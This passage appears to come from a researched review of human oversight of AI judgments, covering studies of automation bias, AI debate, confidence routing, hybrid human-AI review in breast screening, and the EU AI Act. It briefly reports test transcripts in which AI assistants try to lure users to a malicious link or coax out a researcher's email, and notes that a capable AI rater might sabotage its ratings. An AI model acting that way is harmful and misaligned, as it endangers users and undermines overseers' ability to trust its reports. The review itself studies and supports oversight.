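The researchers then compared GPT-4's labels with both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the right labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

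The 0.79 is weak evidence of how good GPT-4 is at the task, because its own suggestions had shaped the answers it was graded against. Those suggestions weren't necessarily wrong. The themes are open to interpretation, the participants weren't experts, and some may have learned from the suggestions how to apply the themes. A second AI would not have been a neutral grader either. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unaided people.

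### Fact-checking Gemini

Jain and colleagues studied a task with clearer right answers. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people and an AI whether each one was accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the job. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

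The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people whom the researchers recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually. Each sentence had five or six human ratings on average, and the majority vote was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore used the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain is modest because the 280 sentences are only 14.6% of the total. It may be slightly smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

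Routing by confidence also keeps many of the AI's errors away from people. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people judged. It was fairly confident about the other 125, so nobody checked them. Even perfect human raters could have caught at most 47% of its errors.

### Verdicts, evidence and debate

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which its confidence was lowest. They divided raters from the same pool, some of whom had taken part in the first round, into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for four of these groups.

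| What raters saw | All sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (estimated from the rest of the row) |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, despite warnings in several places in the software that the AI could be misleading. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Showing only the verdict had no significant effect in those cases, but the groups were too small to show that it was harmless.

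Evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy overall, and it did so without making raters worse when the AI was wrong. This is probably because evidence carries less of the AI's judgment. An AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation can draw the right conclusion without first having to notice that the AI's argument doesn't follow. Evidence also gives raters no answer to copy, so they have to think about what it shows. Raters with evidence spent longer on each sentence than unaided raters, which may have helped. But time can't be the whole explanation, because raters who saw only raw search results took the longest and were no more accurate than unaided raters.

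That comparison also suggests that the evidence was useful because the AI selected the quotations. But choosing what raters see also influences their judgment. In the peer-review study described earlier, a critique that contained no rating may still have drawn four reviewers toward the same score. An AI could mislead a rater with only accurate quotations by leaving out the one page that contradicts a claim. Jain and colleagues' AI had no reason to mislead raters this way, so their results don't show how evidence-only help would work with a model that had one.

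Debate is a better-known proposal for scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that two AIs could argue for opposite answers while a person judged between them, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In Jain and colleagues' version, raters saw two complete outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but they did only about as well as they would have without any help. They may have ignored the debate. It was twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

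### Why the benefit faded

The researchers ran another round with 264 people to collect enough evidence-aided ratings for a majority vote. This vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people from all the earlier rounds could take part, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round makes this more likely. Unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. With routing by confidence, their majority votes gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for raters who saw evidence. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

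Practised raters probably knew how to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's searches helped them less, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. Raters as a group may also have improved because the weaker ones stopped taking part. The original benefit of evidence may have been partly luck, since evidence was the only one of nine forms of help to show an overall improvement.

Paying raters to be accurate did not work as well as changing what they saw. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on its errors as much as they did without the bonus.

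### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues report two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, named after people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the four questions directly, it got three right.

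Participants who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model's 75%. These results are more encouraging for two-sided arguments than those from Jain and colleagues' debate, though the comparison on the model's errors was unplanned.

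They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This will work less well with models that contradict themselves less often.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

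The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Legal, medical and language experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a beginner.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they had done their research, even when the answer was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer didn't prevent this. A wrong answer often includes several true statements, and someone who looks these up and finds them correct may come to trust the conclusion too. This is a risk for any safeguard that relies on reviewers to look things up after reading an AI's answer.

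Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people is too few to prove anything, and they weren't assigned at random, but the pattern is what we would expect if GPT-4's answers had moved both strong and weak participants' scores toward its own accuracy of 75%.

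### Was the early optimism justified?

A well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more hopeful results. People who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the improvement may have had little to do with people's skill at questioning the model. On exam-style factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

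People can improve on a model's results when they know answers that it gets wrong. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and a model gets 70% right, both on those 30 and on the other 70. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the rest, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. But if the model gets all 30 of the person's questions right, it gets only 40 of the others right, so the same strategy gets 30 + 40 = 70, no better than the model alone. As models learn more, the second case becomes more common and people have less to add.

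The reanalysis doesn't settle whether longer conversations cause more mistakes, because harder questions may lead to both. People who used the model also scored higher than the model did alone on a reading comprehension test, where the length of the conversation made no difference.

### A wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether Jain and colleagues' approach works beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. In the deception tasks, people read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

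The researchers left out one of the nine sets of questions, on which the AI was nearly always right. On the test questions from the other eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of about three people. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People could add little because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

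Other participants answered 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. They saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. When the AI's main answer was right, their accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 43.5% for unaided people. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 19.3% for unaided people, and the difference was not significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and 61% of responses followed the AI when it was wrong. But unlike the full output in Jain and colleagues' study, the suggestions didn't lower people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong. Most people would have got these questions wrong anyway, so they had few right answers to give up. It is more worrying that the AI's help did so little on the questions where people most needed it.

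In a third method, the AI chose which questions people saw, so they couldn't correct a mistake if it never showed them the relevant question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to people, and then combined all the answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of which concerned whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method gave the wrong final answer on every deception case in the test.

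### Debates between newer models

Debate has done better in a recent test with a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A comparison group questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

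The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken view of the topic, so the result shows that debate can correct mistaken views. But an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining individuals' answers after the debate worked better, and small groups made the right decision 65.3% of the time when their votes gave more weight to confident members. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

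The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in real life. An adviser that is wrong half the time is useless to anyone who trusts it, whereas a strong model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should compare their methods with an AI that gives the answer it considers best. They knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten that standard with a leading model. Carro and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

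The researchers also tested AI models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Even before reading the debates, both models were far more accurate than the human judges, partly because the researchers hadn't given the models mistaken beliefs in this version of the test.

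### Are unaided raters worth keeping independent?

Xu and colleagues' results give some support to the view that unaided people are now such weak judges that protecting their independence isn't worth the trouble. The majority of their human raters was right on only about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong (8.9% out of 31.1%). When only one of the two was right, it was the AI about three times in four. A company that wanted the most accurate rating on each factual question would therefore do worse if it let people overrule the AI whenever they disagreed. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was a small model, so the gap between people and the best AI raters is probably wider.

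But the study doesn't measure how good independent human judgment can be. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, and even the "unaided" ones could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their errors may have come from an AI. Raters can also improve without seeing the verdict of the AI they are checking. In Jain and colleagues' study, practice raised individual accuracy by more than 7 points.

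Average accuracy is also a poor measure of what people contribute. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people and the AI were about equally accurate (83.3% and 81.7%), but their errors hardly overlapped. People noticed manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing someone to reveal a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as suspicious links. If people had seen the AI's verdicts first, they might have missed more of the manipulation. Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI might sabotage its ratings, in which case its accuracy on ordinary questions would be no reason to trust it.

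Independent ratings are also useful even if people are no more accurate than the AI on average. We know that Jain and colleagues' AI rater was right 87.7% of the time only because trained fact-checkers had supplied answers to compare it with. If those fact-checkers had seen its verdicts first, the figure might have been as inflated as GPT-4's 0.79. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI overtakes the experts who provide them. Some ratings are also meant to record what people want, and a rater who adopts the AI's view no longer provides that information.

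The reply is therefore stronger for everyday factual ratings than for the ratings developers use to measure how good an AI is. A company could let AI do most of the everyday rating, perhaps with people judging the uncertain cases from evidence alone. It would still need a smaller set of ratings from well-trained people who had not seen the AI's answers, including ratings of cases where the AI was confident.

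## Which ways of arranging a review keep human and AI judgments apart?

The surest way to stop an AI from influencing a reviewer is never to show the reviewer the AI's answer. An organization can collect the two judgments separately and combine them with a fixed rule. Combining them this way can produce more accurate decisions than giving people AI advice, but it doesn't always catch more of the AI's errors, because the rule may give the AI's judgment too much weight.

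### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice. Each final answer therefore matches at least one person's independent judgment.

For yes-or-no questions, this is a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. Let h be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If all their errors are independent:

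accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them. In the third, only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer is right on 80% of cases and the AI on 90%. The terms are then 72%, 6.4% and 14.4%, so the tree is right on 92.8% of cases. The same reviewer reached 84.5% with AI advice. The reviewer and the AI disagree on 26% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.26 people per case.

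Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, worked out the decision the rule would have produced, and compared it with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

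The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the difference could be due to chance. Across all ten, the advantage was about 4.5 points. The tree also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, did about equally well in two and did worse in three. All three worse results came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a person breaking ties would be almost guessing and would reject many of the AI's right answers.

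The extra accuracy requires more work, because the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, although a supplementary table gives 20% for one group of colonoscopy experts. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this additional person, because the researchers compared it with one advised person, not two. They also reanalysed old data, so nobody has yet shown that people would judge as carefully if they knew that an AI and perhaps a colleague were judging the same case.

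Whether the tree beats AI advice depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first reviewers and 5.6 points for the strongest, but it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and save its best specialists for the disagreements.

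### Why the tree misses more of the AI's errors

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. So although this arrangement kept human judgment completely independent, it was a weaker check on the AI than ordinary advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people who received advice.

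The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who was right? | Person with AI advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time | Sided with the AI 71% of the time |
| The first person | Kept their own answer 80% of the time | Sided with the first person 47% of the time |

In the tree, a wrong answer from the AI becomes final if either person agrees with it, so both people have to be right to overturn it. A person who sees the AI's advice but knows the right answer only has to stick with it. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers sided with the right answer less than half the time, probably because many of the cases that mislead an AI also mislead people.

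People with AI advice rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, but they also rejected it 66% of the time when it was right, so the 80% makes them look more discerning than they were. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell right advice from wrong from how readily they reject advice in general. The theory's measure of discrimination, d′, is 0 for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong and 1 for someone who adopts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. The average adoption rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, give a d′ of only about 0.4. People with AI advice caught more of its errors mainly because they seldom changed their minds.

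Other errors get through because the tree never reviews a case on which the first person and the AI agree. In these datasets, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. The first person disagreed with its wrong answer in only 13% of cases, so they agreed on a wrong answer in roughly 10%. That is more than four in ten of the AI's errors, and about 15% of the answers that the tree accepted without a second person. These shared errors don't explain the 12-point gap, because advised people also tend to keep a wrong answer that the AI shares. But they limit how many errors the tree can catch, however good the tie-breaker is.

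Applying the tie-breakers' real success rates to the worked example brings both problems together. The tree's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 88.5%, still better than the advised reviewer's 84.5%. Its catch rate is only 38%, compared with 64% for the advised reviewer. (The gap is wider than in the real data partly because this reviewer starts with the right answer on 80% of the AI's errors.)

At 88.5%, the tree is also slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree beat the human vote by 2 to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six. An organization that cared only about average accuracy would have used the AI alone. The tree makes more sense where a human has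 to be responsible for each decision, or where nobody is sure that the AI will stay as accurate as it has been.

A hospital can also adjust the tree to favour one kind of error over another. Many AIs give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a mole is cancerous, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which the answer counts as "cancer". If the cut-off is zero, the AI's answer is always "cancer", so one doctor's suspicion is enough for a positive result. If the cut-off is at its maximum, the AI's answer is never "cancer", so a positive result requires both doctors to suspect cancer. A hospital that considers missed tumours worse than false alarms can choose a low cut-off.

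### Who sees what in breast screening

Breast screening programmes in Europe already have two people, usually radiologists, read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles difficult cases. The two readings aren't always independent, since in the UK the second reader may know what the first decided, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026). Two large Swedish trials added an AI to this process but differed in how much of its output the radiologists could see.

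In the ScreenTrustCAD trial (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*), two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. During this first reading, neither radiologist could see the other's verdict or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with all the AI's scores and markings available, then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because all three had read the same mammograms, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

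| Readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found 11 more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. It would also have sent 21% more mammograms to discussion, because the AI and the radiologists often found different things suspicious.

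Subtracting the first row from the last gives the figures for the 1,898 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The panels recalled 87 of the women (4.6%), compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. The low rate may have been right, since most of the flags raised only by the AI were probably false alarms. But 19 of the 87 women (22%) had cancer, compared with 15% of the other recalled women. This suggests that panels wanted stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, though with so few women the difference could be due to chance.

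The first readings were independent, but the panels that settled disagreements knew which readers, human or AI, had flagged each case. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two human readers had flagged nothing made the panels more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If so, the panels relied on the AI too little. Some of the 1,811 women whose AI-only flags the panels dismissed may have had cancer, so the researchers planned a later follow-up.

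Such dismissals can lead readers to miss cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service to test an AI in place of the second reader, with pairs of human readers settling the cases that went to arbitration. The pairs overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly called for a recall. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next one.

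The human readers often had reason to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had failed to mark it correctly, so a radiologist who examined the marked area would have found nothing wrong there. In 24 other cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, but the readers still dismissed it. Three-quarters of the 93 cases came with earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration. Perhaps readers thought an area was harmless because it had looked much the same for years.

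### A trial that did not keep them apart

The other Swedish trial, MASAI, used an AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Those in roughly the top tenth got two readers and the rest one. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the images without them. Second readers could see the first reader's assessment, as they normally do in that region. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

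A MASAI radiologist therefore received the AI's score as a first opinion and its marks as a second one. Results were still good despite this weaker separation. In Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, AI-supported screening found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, while standard double reading found 262 among a similar number. AI-supported screening also needed 44% fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms.

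The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one, because finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that fewer dangerous ones are missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference was not significant, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

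MASAI shows that a programme can work very well without keeping human and AI judgments apart, but not how well radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, only one radiologist, who already knew the score, could catch the error. As in the worked example, better overall results could hide a drop in the share of AI mistakes that radiologists caught.

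Some results from Germany suggest that it is worth checking whether an AI's "normal" tag makes radiologists look less closely at a mammogram. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists who used an AI found 20 cancers in mammograms it had tagged as normal, among 260,739 women screened (7.7 per 100,000). In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 such cancers among 201,079 women (12.4 per 100,000). The numbers are small enough for the difference to be chance, and the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. But we would expect a difference in this direction if the tag did make radiologists less careful.

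### Software that asks for the human's answer first

Many organizations will want reviewers to see the AI's reasoning at some point, because it can help them correct mistakes. Record-first software shows reviewers the AI's answer only after they have recorded their own. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system of this kind for judging documents such as grant proposals and research papers. Reviewers complete their own evaluation, then see it beside the AI's. The software highlights the differences and gives the AI's reasons for each criterion, with passages from the document. Reviewers can mark mistakes in the AI's reasoning, and the system keeps a log.

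Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on a single research paper and did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors. The trials described earlier, in which reviewers answered first, suggest that it would help a little, but that reviewers would still give up some right answers once they saw the AI's. Highlighting differences could also draw attention away from mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share. The log may be the most useful part, since a manager could use it to see how often reviewers change their answers and in which direction.

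### Measuring the catch rate

An organization can use a blinded sample to measure how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch, which none of these arrangements measures. It picks some cases at random and gives them to reviewers who never see the AI's output. Specialists, or later events such as a cancer diagnosis, then establish the right answers. The results give the AI's error rate and the share of its errors that reviewers catch unaided. They also include errors that the reviewers and the AI both make, provided that the specialists check the cases where the two agree. Comparing the blinded reviewers with colleagues who see the AI's answers shows how much the AI's influence lowers the catch rate.

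The main drawback of hiding the AI's answers from reviewers is that a good AI makes few errors to learn from. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases and an organization hides its answers on 500 cases, about ten of those will contain an AI error. If the reviewers get eight of the ten right, their true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%.

An organization can get more data by seeding the AI's output with known errors and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 60 out of 100, the true correction rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

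Seeding can also give an estimate of how many real errors remain:

real errors in total = real errors caught / share of seeded errors caught

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors (60%) and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and they missed 8. This assumes real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, there were 40 and they missed 28.

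Invented errors are often too easy to spot, as the experiments with doctors suggested, so the best errors to seed are mistakes the AI has actually made. A screening programme could use old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer but whose scans the AI scored as low-risk. The organization also has to remove every seeded error before anyone acts on it, and keep seeded errors rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually watchful.

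*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes close to such a test. A human second reader followed an AI first reader on a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. In 1,760 readings, the humans missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and the humans had dismissed its correct warning in the other 13. A test with easy invented errors would not reveal how much the humans' misses overlapped with the AI's. To calculate a catch rate, we would also need to know how many of the AI's misses the humans found.

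### Choosing an arrangement for the job

The best arrangement depends on whether the aim is to be right as often as possible or to catch the AI's errors. The table applies several arrangements to the worked example, assuming that everyone's errors are independent and that the specialist is right 95% of the time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Catch rate | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 0% | 0 |
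| One reviewer with AI advice | 84.5% | 64% | 1 |
| Tree with an ordinary tie-breaker | 92.8% | 64% | 1.26 |
| Tree with a specialist as tie-breaker | 96.7% | 76% | 1.26 |
| Two separate reviewers, and a specialist if either disagrees with the AI | 97.5% | 91% | 2.42 |

The tree with a specialist makes the best use of people if the goal is average accuracy. The last arrangement is less than one point more accurate and needs almost twice as many people. Its extra reviewer helps much more with catching the AI's errors, because a single dissent is enough to bring in the specialist. ScreenTrustCAD's three-reader arrangement worked similarly, since any one reader could send a mammogram to the panel.

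These catch rates are optimistic, because real specialists will also find some of the AI's errors hard. If the specialist were right on only 47% of those errors, like Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers, the last arrangement would catch 45% of them. Another opinion on the same evidence may therefore be a poor way to settle a disagreement. In breast screening, a recalled woman has more images taken and sometimes a biopsy, which can show whether she has cancer regardless of how anyone read the mammogram. Where further tests like these exist, an organization that wants to catch the AI's errors should use them when a reviewer and the AI disagree, and on a random sample of the cases where they agree.

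## Do laws and liability encourage reviewers to disagree with the AI?

The main European law on human review lets reviewers overrule an AI but doesn't require them to form an independent judgment first. Malpractice law may even discourage doctors from disagreeing with an AI. In experiments, mock jurors blamed a doctor more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

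The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as "high-risk", including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be free to ignore the system in any particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

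Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias but doubt it will achieve much. The article requires awareness of over-reliance but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. The duty falls on providers, although over-reliance also depends on how the organization using the AI arranges the work. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased usually requires knowing the right decision, and many decisions have no known right answer.

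Awareness also may not be enough. In the fact-checking experiments on Google's Gemini, raters followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite several warnings in the software.

Article 14 does not require overseers to form their own judgment before they see the AI's. A company could apparently comply by showing the AI's answer first, with a warning about over-reliance and a button to override the answer.

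The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both people check the same output, so both can anchor on it, and the Act doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict. According to *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their separate checks may be sufficient. An organization could make the checks more independent by giving each person several similar faces without revealing which one the system picked, but the Act doesn't require this. The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

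Elsewhere in the Act, the order of judgments does matter. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* page, an AI can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only improves the result of "a previously completed human activity". Another exemption covers AI that looks for unusual patterns in people's past decisions. According to a further recital, this pattern-finding AI poses less risk because it follows a completed human assessment, which it isn't meant to replace or influence without proper human review.

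Some AI second opinions could therefore fall outside Article 14, as long as they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome. Regulators should read the second condition strictly, because people who answer first still abandon many correct answers after seeing the AI's. But companies can't escape the rules just by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

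### When the rules take effect

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply. It and the other high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

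Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling new units of the same model. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

The Act's AI literacy duty already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, may still require human involvement.

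### Can a review requirement make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good. He wrote that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting only those. He also argued that requiring human oversight makes an algorithm seem safe anyway, so governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

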